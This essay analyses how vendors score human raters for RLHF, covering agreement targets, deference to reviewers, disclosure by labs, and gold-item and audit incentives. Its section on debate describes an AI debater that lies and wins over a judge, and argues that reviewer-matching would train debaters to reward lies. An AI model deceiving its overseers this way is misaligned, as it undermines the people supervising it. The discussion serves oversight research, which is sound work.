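Penalties also affect which tasks raters take when they can skip. If a match earns g and a mismatch loses L, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of a match is above L / (g + L). That threshold is 80% when a mismatch loses four times what a match earns. A rater who is 70% sure should therefore skip even with a careful reviewer, because the honest choice passes only 66% of the time. Close comparisons then go to other raters or go unrated. A rule against skipping keeps them in the data but forces raters to risk the penalty.

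A high target can be out of reach for an honest rater. Suppose a vendor demands 97% agreement with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. A rater who never made a mistake would score 90%. To reach 97%, the rater would have to copy 70% of the reviewer's mistakes and get everything else right.

GlobalLogic's 97% target may have come close to creating this situation. The Texas worker who described the target to AWU-CWA and TechEquity said that raters had to meet it using Google Docs that didn't cover the range of AI responses they saw each day. It is unclear how the firm calculated the figure. If most checks were simple, such as whether an answer contained a banned word, 97% might be a fair target. It would be hard for raters to reach when judging which of two good answers is more helpful, unless they knew the reviewer's preferences.

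### Yes-men and beauty contests

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why a worker may tell a supervisor what the supervisor already believes. In its economic model, the firm can judge work only by comparing it with a supervisor's opinion, so its attempt to motivate workers also gives them a reason to conform, even if no one is vain or enjoys flattery.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and the harder the employee works, the better the estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages investigation, because two good estimates of the same quantity tend to be close. But an employee who can also find out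 what the boss thinks will put effort into that instead, and the boss learns nothing new.

The same thing can happen when raters give scores on a scale. If the vendor rewards a rater for scoring close to the reviewer, the rater does best by submitting the score they expect the reviewer to give. A rater who thinks an answer deserves four out of five, but knows that the reviewer usually marks a point lower, has an incentive to give it three.

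In this model, a boss should keep quiet until the employee has reported. Vendors have a harder choice, because raters need feedback to learn the guidelines but also learn from it what reviewers like. Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker, said that Amazon gives few details about suspensions so that scammers can't learn from them. She thinks this also punishes good workers, who never learn what they did wrong.

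Prendergast also found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, because the pay distorts what they report. Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about work that is hard to measure, but in their model the bonus draws effort away from care. A vendor that combines a piece rate with a reviewer's score could run into both problems.

The conflict may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm with the right contract can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. They call these "integrity contracts". Their result means that the fault lies in how a firm rewards agreement, and that a supervisor's checks need not by themselves make people dishonest. It doesn't justify using a plain agreement rate, which is much cruder than an optimal contract.

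John Maynard Keynes described a more extreme version in *The General Theory* (1936). He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice. Each reader has to guess what the others will guess, because they are all trying to match the average. Picking the faces they find prettiest, or even the ones they think most people find prettiest, would be a mistake.

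A rater with one reviewer has a simpler problem than an entrant in Keynes's contest, because the reviewer may just say which answer is better. The problem becomes more like the contest if someone scores the reviewer too. Suppose a senior manager prefers long answers and checks whether reviewers agree. A reviewer who prefers the short answer will pass the long one, and a rater who also prefers the short answer but expects this will choose the long one. The vendor then records three people in agreement, although two of them thought the short answer was better. Paying raters for agreeing with each other can also lead them to guess each other's choices, with no manager involved.

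Keynes's readers also had only taste to guide them, while raters often have facts. If one answer says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other says Sydney, the rater can expect most reviewers to choose Canberra, so an honest judgment is unlikely to be marked wrong. On questions of tone or helpfulness, the rater has fewer facts from which to predict the reviewer's choice.

### Deference in the annotation office

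The best description of workers predicting their reviewer comes from image labeling. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. When asked, people at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

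A large potential client gave the same trial job to several firms, including one in Buenos Aires, and planned to hire the best. The Buenos Aires team had to count the vehicles in footage of a gas station, using categories of its own. Nobody was sure whether an SUV counted as a car, or whether an ambulance needed its own category. Nati, a quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Miceli and colleagues concluded that the guiding question had become what the client would want rather than what the footage contained.

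A reviewer called Elisabeth said she had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she then decided that she had been wrong all along. Normally, an annotator with a doubt went to a reviewer, who could ask a team leader, then a quality analyst and finally the client. Miceli and colleagues found that people took questions up this chain more often than they settled them by discussion among themselves.

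Deferring to the client makes sense when the client's wishes define the task. Whether an SUV counts as a car depends on what the client plans to do with the count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' own labels as one way to validate a rater's work, so a developer may sometimes want raters to match those labels. Deferring makes less sense when the answer is a matter of fact. Annotators at a company in Sofia had to sort photographs of faces by sex, age group and ethnicity. Eva, its founder, said that when in doubt they usually obeyed the client, because the client's interpretation usually made the most sense. But the client wasn't necessarily better than the annotators at telling from a photograph whether a stranger was over 65.

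Staff at both companies deferred to clients, although the Buenos Aires firm paid a steady wage of about $1.70 an hour and the Sofia firm paid most of its annotators by the picture. This deference therefore doesn't seem to depend on piece rates. Some of it probably comes from ordinary hierarchy and the need to keep a customer. Most annotators didn't feel that anyone was forcing an interpretation on them, and they generally found the labels self-evident.

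The pressure can be more explicit on crowdwork platforms. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents, mostly from work in Venezuela and Argentina. It describes instructions that encouraged workers to think about what the client wanted, threatened to ban them from tasks, and defined accuracy arbitrarily. Some workers had written guides to help one another understand the tasks and answer them efficiently. Workers can use such guides to explain badly translated instructions, and also to share which answers pass.

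Raters may also defer to one another. The GlobalLogic worker who complained about changing guidelines said the firm gave the same cases to other raters and held consensus meetings when their ratings differed. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the rating. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the Guardian that discussion between raters can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

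A meeting can correct a mistake if one rater has noticed something the other missed. But if the more stubborn rater wins, the recorded ratings match while reflecting only one person's judgment. A rater who expects to lose the argument could also avoid the meeting by guessing the colleague's rating. The worker didn't describe anyone doing that, or say whether the meetings affected raters' scores.

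The survey, the newspaper interviews and the fieldwork show that the conditions for prediction exist and that some people knowingly try to guess what a client wants. They can't show what share of labels this affects, because none of them compares what raters privately thought with what they submitted.

There is also evidence that deference has limits. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, another study based on interviews and observation in image work, found that workers' backgrounds and perspectives influenced how they collected and labeled data about people's identities. This happened partly because client instructions didn't address those perspectives, and the results could differ from what the client expected. Workers who don't realize that a judgment is open to dispute have no reason to wonder what the client would say, so they label the picture as they see it.

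## Is predicting the reviewer a fault, or is it the job?

A developer that has written down how its model should behave has a good reason to want raters who can predict its reviewers. Suppose the rules require calm answers without exclamation marks. Some raters will like that style and others will find it cold. If they all follow their own taste, the reward model will learn from conflicting labels, and the chatbot's manner will depend on who was working that week. A reviewer who corrects a rater for favoring an answer with exclamation marks is teaching the rule, much as a senior examiner corrects a new one who grades too generously. A good rater can soon predict the reviewer's judgments because both have learned the same rules.

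Enforcing a standard also makes it clear whom to blame when a chatbot behaves badly, because the developer both wrote the rules and made raters follow them. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto makes this point in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, and adds that developers have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to users.

This argument justifies predicting the reviewer only when the reviewer's judgments are a good guide to what the standard requires, and those of a reviewer who simply goes by length are not. It also holds only if the judgment is the developer's to make, and for many rating tasks it isn't.

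### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne separates three roles a rater can have. Under extension, raters judge as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. The designers can overrule a label they think is wrong, because the aim was to reproduce their own view. Under evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, which may be a fact about the world or about what some community believes.

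If raters have authority, their choice counts because of who they are, like a vote, and the designers have a reason to follow it even if they disagree. Coyne thinks this authority belongs to a random or representative group, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", and not to a lone rater. He thinks the developer must also agree to be bound by the group's choice.

The table gives his advice on whom to hire, what to ask and how to check the work.

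| Purpose of the label | Whom to hire | A suitable question | Does checking for agreement make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, with the designers or with other raters |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes, with other raters |
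| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | No |

Predicting the reviewer helps when labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, provided the reviewer judges as the designers would, but when labels are meant to be evidence about facts, a predicted label adds nothing to the reviewer's own. Suppose a rater and a reviewer each pick the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the rater instead predicts the reviewer perfectly, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The rater's quality score goes up,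 even though the developer is now paying two people for one person's judgment.

When the developer wants to know what a community thinks, the labels should reflect its disagreements. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, about 30% of raters should label it offensive, but raters who all predict the same reviewer will make opinion look unanimous. The labels also lose any authority they would have had from coming from representative citizens, because a thousand citizens who all predict the same reviewer are in effect giving one person's opinion.

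### Three tasks

Coyne recommends extension for tone, because no fact settles which tone is right and the product belongs to the developer. If a bank's style guide asks its chatbot to be neutral, a rater should choose an answer that just answers the customer's question over one that opens by calling it a great question, even if the rater enjoys the warmer one. Coyne allows that raters may know something about customers that the designers don't. A rater who thinks customers will find the neutral answer rude should say so in a comment, because a label that departs from the guide looks the same as a mistake.

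Suppose a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is fluent and reassuring. The other correctly warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels. The rater is a pharmacist, but the reviewer is not and prefers the reassuring answer. Coyne treats questions like this as a matter of evidence, because the designers know no more about medicines than the raters do. A pharmacist who predicts the reviewer's choice isn't using the knowledge the developer is paying for.

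On a medical question, the developer presumably wants the truth. Coyne points out that designers who want to track a fact should choose raters who are good at tracking it, not raters who are attuned to the designers. So even if raters are there to extend the developer's judgment, predicting the reviewer fails by the developer's own standard. A reviewer who knows no pharmacology could still check whether the pharmacist cited a source and whether that source supports the label.

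The hardest case is a moral question on which people disagree, such as whether it is wrong to help a dying parent end their life. A rater might have to choose between an answer that argues it isn't wrong and one that sets out the main positions without taking a side. Coyne thinks evidence is the wrong role where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, but that either extension or authority could be right. If the developer has a policy of staying neutral, even a rater who strongly supports assisted dying should choose the neutral answer, and predicting the reviewer is again the job. If the developer has promised to let the public decide, its reviewers should not score the raters' choices.

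Coyne prefers authority for political controversies, because leaving such choices to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The example is debatable because the question has a factual answer, as he acknowledges, and a representative group could vote for the chatbot to withhold it.

A developer can also promise one role and enforce another. Suppose 60 of 100 representative raters prefer the answer that takes a side on assisted dying, but 50 of those 60 switch because they expect the reviewer to want neutrality. The labels are then 90 to 10 for the neutral answer, and the developer can say the public asked for it. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch "misattribution" and warns that it makes responsibility appear to pass to the raters, although the developer has kept most of the control.

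Removing the reviewer would make ordinary vendor raters' labels more independent, but the labels still wouldn't represent public opinion, because vendors don't recruit representative samples.

Many answers raise several of these issues at once. The reply about lithium has both a tone and a factual claim, and a rater who must give one overall verdict has to combine judgments of the two. Coyne's main recommendation is to split such judgments up and treat each part differently. A vendor could then score raters against the style guide on tone and leave the pharmacist's view of the medicine alone.

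*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support for splitting. Crowdworkers who rated helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They also agreed more with the researchers. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels were better, but it suggests that some of the original disagreement came from people weighing the two qualities differently. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each quality when the ratings are split.

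### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of raters in 2022

OpenAI openly chose extension for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that "we are aligning to our preferences". They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and through Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank a model's answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded each candidate's replies to delicate prompts, looking for an average of six out of seven. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

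InstructGPT's screening is milder than the reviewer audits at today's vendors. A hiring test gives candidates a reason to guess what the company wants on the day they take it, while a running quality score gives raters that reason on every task.

The instructions also went beyond extension by inviting raters' own preferences. In borderline cases, the guide for the final evaluations told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. The guide also asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne thinks such wording leaves raters unsure whose idea of those qualities to apply. Some may then apply the company's idea and others their own, so the labels would measure a mixture of the two.

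He also criticizes OpenAI for asking candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech, because that treats raters as sources of evidence. But his own exception seems to cover this question, since researchers who want to catch insults they wouldn't recognize need raters who know more than they do.

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, its predecessor, at about the same rate as the screened group. They also agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. So the screening doesn't seem to have selected people with unusual tastes, and it can't be the reason raters agreed with each other.

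Anthropic took a nearly opposite approach. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. But when the researchers chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 prolific Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a few for very poor work but didn't filter anyone by agreement.

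When Bai and colleagues later compared labels, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which the paper called poor. Two people would agree about that often if each picked the better answer 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent. Two careful people with different ideas of what is helpful might also agree that often, and the figure alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. An agreement rate of 63% is bad if the raters' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, but it may be acceptable if they were supposed to supply their own. In that case, a much higher rate might have meant that they had worked out what the researchers liked.

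The crowdworkers didn't reliably check facts, even without a reviewer. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check much, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If labels are meant as evidence about facts, raters need the time and knowledge to check those facts, as well as the freedom to disagree.

### What developers disclose now

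It is hard to tell which role the leading developers give their raters today. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that people outside a lab normally don't see its instructions to raters. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, but Lambert has put a recovered copy online. He lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

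*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed which companies they scored and which questions they asked. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing its instructions, because it was unclear whether it still used the ones it had published in earlier research. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the company's main sources of new human-generated data as "Not disclosed".

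The chipmaker NVIDIA is more open. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five independent raters. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software. They could search the internet but not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. These rules suit raters whose job is to supply evidence.

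The later processing assumed that each comparison had one right answer. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that were closest to each other and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of this score, so it doesn't show how much the raters agreed beforehand. Dropping a comparison is reasonable if the raters disagreed because some of them missed something, but if they disagreed about values, it removes the cases where a developer most needs to know what people think.

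They also noticed that raters from Scale AI gave stronger verdicts than raters from a second vendor, Translated, who more often called one answer only slightly better. They suspect that Scale AI may "explicitly or implicitly" train its raters to be decisive, although Translated's raters worked on different and possibly easier prompts. If so, some of the apparent strength of people's preferences comes from how a vendor trains its raters.

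### The judge that oversight proposals assume

Several proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check unaided still rely on a human judge. Irving and Askell (2019) discuss one of these, called debate, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the transcript and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that honesty will be the best strategy, because an honest debater can point out the flaw in a misleading argument.

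In their example, one debater recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, but must follow the exchange, check what can be checked and give up a first impression that turns out to be wrong.

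Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge would reach better answers than they could alone, but a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter a bias would teach the debaters to supply them. Their intuition is that debate may work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. In an informal trial, a layperson misunderstood a computer science question and sided with the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a second trial they let the judge ask questions throughout, but a rater with a five-minute allowance doesn't have time for that.

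If the judge is paid for matching a reviewer, the debaters will learn to argue about what the reviewer is likely to believe, even if the judge is as careful as the proposal requires. When the honest debater has persuaded the judge, but the judge expects the reviewer to side with the liar, the judge is more likely to pass by naming the liar as the winner, and training then rewards the lie.

Irving and Askell use a game played with real money to show how far a judgment can differ from a prediction. One player hands money to a second, who chooses how much to give back. They suggest learning what is right in that community by asking experienced players how much the second player should return. Asking how much most people do return would get a prediction instead.

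Irving and Askell don't rule out checking judges. One of their ideas is to compare a judge's verdicts with those of experts, or of people who have had more time to think. But researchers can test such a filter only on questions whose answers they already know, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. If good judgment carries over from one subject to another, a developer could select judges using questions with known answers and leave their verdicts on the rest unscored. Irving and Askell list whether it carries over as a question for experiments to settle.

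In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) extend the same call for social science to ordinary preference labels. They point out that raters may read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and that developers can mistake these different readings for a disagreement about values. They want developers to test, before training on labels, whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated later or reworded. Such tests could expose raters who click at random or have no real opinion, but probably not a rater who has learned that the reviewer likes long answers, because that rater will choose the long answer every time.

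## How well can gold items and audits detect careless rating?

Imagine a rater who picks the right answer 90% of the time when reading carefully and 50% of the time when guessing. The vendor hides 20 gold items among the rater's tasks and requires at least 16 correct answers. If the rater judges a share η of the tasks carefully and guesses on the rest, the chance of getting any one gold item right is

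P(correct) = 0.9η + 0.5(1 − η) = 0.5 + 0.4η

The share η is the rater's attention rate. The table shows how often the rater passes at different attention rates, and how often they would pass if the vendor used 100 gold items and kept the 80% pass mark.

| Attention rate | Passes with 20 gold items | Passes with 100 gold items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 63% | 56% |
| 50% | 24% | 2% |
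| 25% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

A test with 20 gold items reliably catches a rater who guesses on every task, but a rater who guesses on a quarter of the tasks passes more than half the time. Even a rater who always paid attention would have an 89% chance of failing at least once in 50 weeks if tested weekly, which is how often Telus rates its workers. At some vendors, a failure can lead to an unpaid suspension.

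The table assumes that an inattentive rater is right half the time, but one who follows a surface cue can do better. If the longer answer is right on 16 of the 20 gold items, a rater who always picks the longer answer passes without reading either one. The vendor can prevent this by choosing gold items so that the longer answer is right on half of them.

### When raters can tell which items are gold

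A rater who recognizes all 20 gold items can read those carefully, guess on everything else, and still pass 96% of the time. If one task in ten is gold, the rater reads only 20 tasks out of 200. About half of the other 180 labels will be wrong, while the rater's quality score implies that only a tenth are. Recognizing only half of the gold items helps much less, since a rater who guesses on the other ten passes just 21% of the time.

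A single rater may find gold items hard to spot, but *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that workers who pool information about the tasks they see can infer which ones are probably gold. Gold items are expensive to write, so a vendor has few of them and shows each one to many workers. As a result, each one turns up more often than an ordinary task.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, estimated how much time workers could save by pooling what they knew to spot gold items. They replayed the logs of real jobs in which people had classified political texts, assuming that every worker took part and ignored any task that didn't look like gold. In some versions of the first job, workers could finish in a fifth of the usual time once enough information had built up. In a second, larger job, they could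 save about half their time. Average accuracy on the gold items stayed above the platform's 70% pass mark in both jobs. The savings would have been negligible if only a tenth of the workers had taken part.

A larger gold set makes this harder, but in their example, raising the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the cost of the work.

In a second experiment, Checco and colleagues tested how workers actually behave when they can identify gold items. They asked 244 workers to read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and say whether each one mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers saw a marker on every gold item. They spent more time on the marked items, but their accuracy on the others didn't fall. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers who saw no markers. The researchers suggest that people may work better when they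 aren't worrying about a hidden test. However, the workers knew that the markers came from the people running the task, which may have encouraged good behavior. The tasks were also quick, so guessing would have saved less time than on a ten-minute comparison of two answers.

Some researchers show workers which items are gold. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers doing labeling tasks, such as marking objects in images, got feedback from gold items they could see. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than doing only one of these, and adding warnings and bonuses raised it further. Gold items used this way also train workers, and a vendor loses that benefit when it hides both the items and the results.

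### Why raters ease off as checking improves

Raters may also adjust their attention to the test, even if they can't tell which items are gold. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyze this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it can't fully observe. The company offers base pay plus a bonus for passing a check on n items. The rater then chooses an attention rate, which the company never sees. The rater's payoff is

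U = G(pay) − E(η)

where G is the value the rater places on the money and E is the cost of the effort. Attention costs more as it rises, and the last few points may be the most tiring. The rater also dislikes risk, and would take a certain $10 over a coin toss between $5 and $15.

Under a pass/fail bonus, extra care earns a rater more money only when it turns a fail into a pass. With few checks, luck has a large effect on the score, so even a careful rater could fail and gains something from being more careful. With many checks, the score closely reflects how careful the rater is. A rater well above the pass mark is then almost certain to pass and gains almost nothing from extra care, so it makes sense to ease off until any further drop would put the bonus at risk.

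The size of this effect depends on the bonus and on how tiring the work is. Suppose the rater from the opening example can earn a $10 bonus, and finds full attention as unpleasant as losing $4 and half attention as unpleasant as losing $2. Suppose also that the rater doesn't mind risk, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The pass mark is always 80%, which is the average score of a rater with an attention rate of 75%.

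| Gold items | Attention rate that pays the rater best | Chance of passing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 96% |
| 100 | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 83% | over 99% |

More checking makes this rater less careful because the pass mark stays the same. With 1,000 items, the vendor can raise the mark to 87%, and a fully attentive rater would still pass 99.9% of the time. The attention rate that earns the rater the most would then rise to about 99%. Precise checking therefore helps most when the vendor uses it to set a higher pass mark.

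Raters can ease off this precisely only if they know roughly where the pass mark is. Many probably don't, given how unclear respondents to the union survey found their employers' standards. But keeping the pass mark secret also leaves careful raters unsure whether they will pass.

### Pass/fail bonuses and linear bonuses

Liu and colleagues compare the pass/fail bonus with a linear bonus, which pays a little more for each checked item the rater gets right. They measure each scheme by the company's loss, meaning how far it falls short of what it could achieve if it could see attention directly and pay for it. As the number of checked items, n, grows, the losses shrink in proportion to

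pass/fail bonus: 1 / √(n log n)

linear bonus: 1 / n

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3 under a pass/fail bonus and by 4 under a linear one. These figures describe only how fast the losses shrink, not their initial size, so a pass/fail bonus could still do better when there are few checks.

The loss comes mostly from the extra pay the company must offer raters for accepting risk. Raters who respond to the test stay only slightly above the pass mark, where bad luck can still cost them the bonus. If their attention never changed, the chance of wrongly failing a good rater would fall exponentially as the vendor added checks. Under a linear bonus, one unlucky item costs the rater only a small part of the pay, and the luck averages out as the number of items, n, grows. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can make the loss shrink faster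 than 1/n.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion depends on raters being able to adjust their attention by small amounts. In an earlier paper, Frick, Iijima and Ishii assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, and found that pass/fail bonuses then work best, with losses that shrink exponentially. Liu and colleagues' assumption seems to fit rating better, since a rater can always check one more claim or one fewer.

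If raters didn't mind risk, only their average pay would matter to them, so a linear bonus would bring the loss to zero even with a single check. This would also require pay to vary as widely as the contract specified, which is unrealistic for people earning about $15 an hour.

The linear bonus gives the company less control over how carefully raters work, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a follow-up by mostly the same researchers. Each rater's level of care depends on how tiring they find the work, which the company doesn't know. If the company uses a pass mark instead, it can set a standard and make the bonus large enough for raters to meet it.

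### Checking against an expert

Most preference tasks have no answer fixed in advance, so a vendor may ask an expert to judge a sample of a rater's pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues show that this tells the vendor little when the answers are close in quality. In their model, the chance of agreement is

P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2, with c = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Here p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 95%, c is 0.81, and a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time and a half-attentive one about 70%. If both are 70%, c is only 0.16, and the fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time and the half-attentive one 54%.

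A vendor would need to check about 40 of the clear pairs, or about 1,700 of the close ones, to tell those two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. An expert's disagreement with a rater on a close pair is very weak evidence of carelessness, although the rater may still lose points for it.

Liu and colleagues used four public preference datasets, which mix clear and close pairs, to calculate how many checks a company would need to separate fully attentive raters from less attentive ones. Three of the datasets required 100 to 500 checks to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, even when the test used exact information about how divided people were on each pair. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit could mean re-judging several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues observe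 that a company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the rating.

### Checking raters against themselves

Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some of the same pairs twice and counting how often they make the same choice. A rater who guesses will match the earlier choice half the time. A careful rater should usually match it, even on a pair that divides other people, because the comparison is with the rater's own taste. The chance of a match is

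P(same choice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ measures how unstable a careful rater's choices are. If δ is zero, a fully attentive rater always gives the same answer and a half-attentive one does so 75% of the time. A vendor needs few repeats to see a difference that large, and it needs no expert.

The method works well only if δ is small, and it may not be. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If all ten were paying full attention, 68% implies a δ of 0.64. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 as the main setting in their simulations of pay schemes. The sample is small. δ is also probably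 lower than 0.64 in a forced choice, because people could answer "about the same" on the second visit and this counted as a mismatch, but it would have to be far lower to justify 0.02.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found that in existing datasets, the same person often gives clearly different scores to very similar prompts and answers. Other kinds of judgment may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. They were highly consistent with themselves but agreed only modestly with each other about similarity of meaning. An audit based on agreement could have marked some of them as careless because they saw the pairs differently.

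Reversing the order of the two answers when a comparison is repeated catches raters who always click on the left, because they contradict themselves on every repeat. It misses raters who always pick the longer answer or the one the reviewer would prefer, and a bonus for consistency could encourage those habits. Suppose a vendor shows 20 repeats and requires 16 matches. A careful rater who makes the same choice on 68% of repeats would pass 18% of the time, while one who always picks the longer answer would pass every time. A rater could also pass by keeping notes. Repeats are therefore better for finding raters who click at random than for deciding who gets a bonus.

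### Gold items that look like ordinary work

Liu and colleagues' follow-up paper gives two rules for choosing gold items. First, the answer should be nearly certain, so that a mistake is good evidence of carelessness. In the opening example, if the vendor had the wrong answer for 5% of gold items, a fully attentive rater's chance of failing would rise from 4% to 14%. Second, gold items should resemble the rest of the work, so that raters treat them the same way.

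To find such items cheaply, the researchers run a reward model over the pairs awaiting labels and select those where it predicts most confidently which answer people would prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest that human experts then review the selected pairs.

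They tested the second rule with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to questions, mostly about harmful or illegal acts, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold items looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two items with a sentence added to the prompt that identified the item as an attention check and gave the response to select.

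The researchers then compared people's accuracy on the seven ordinary items.

| Type of gold item | Got both gold items right | Missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced their own answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic items separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better than the announced ones, probably because the two kinds test different things. One announced item had an added instruction to select a reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who compared the two replies carefully but missed the instruction would have failed the item.

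Both differences are less than one item in seven, and with 45 people in each group, the four-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The researchers also needed ordinary items with fairly clear answers to measure accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how well either type of gold item predicts care on hard comparisons. It also had no group without gold items, so it can't show whether gold items make people more careful.

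Two gold items are also very few, since someone who guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right. For real use, the paper recommends a few dozen, or up to about a hundred.

### Why hard cases go unchecked

The main weakness of gold items is that they are usually easy, because the first rule requires a nearly certain answer. The two in the Prolific experiment were pairs where a reward model put the chance of the expected preference above 99.99%. Passing them shows that a rater is paying some attention, but it is weak evidence that the same rater would spend ten minutes checking a drug interaction.

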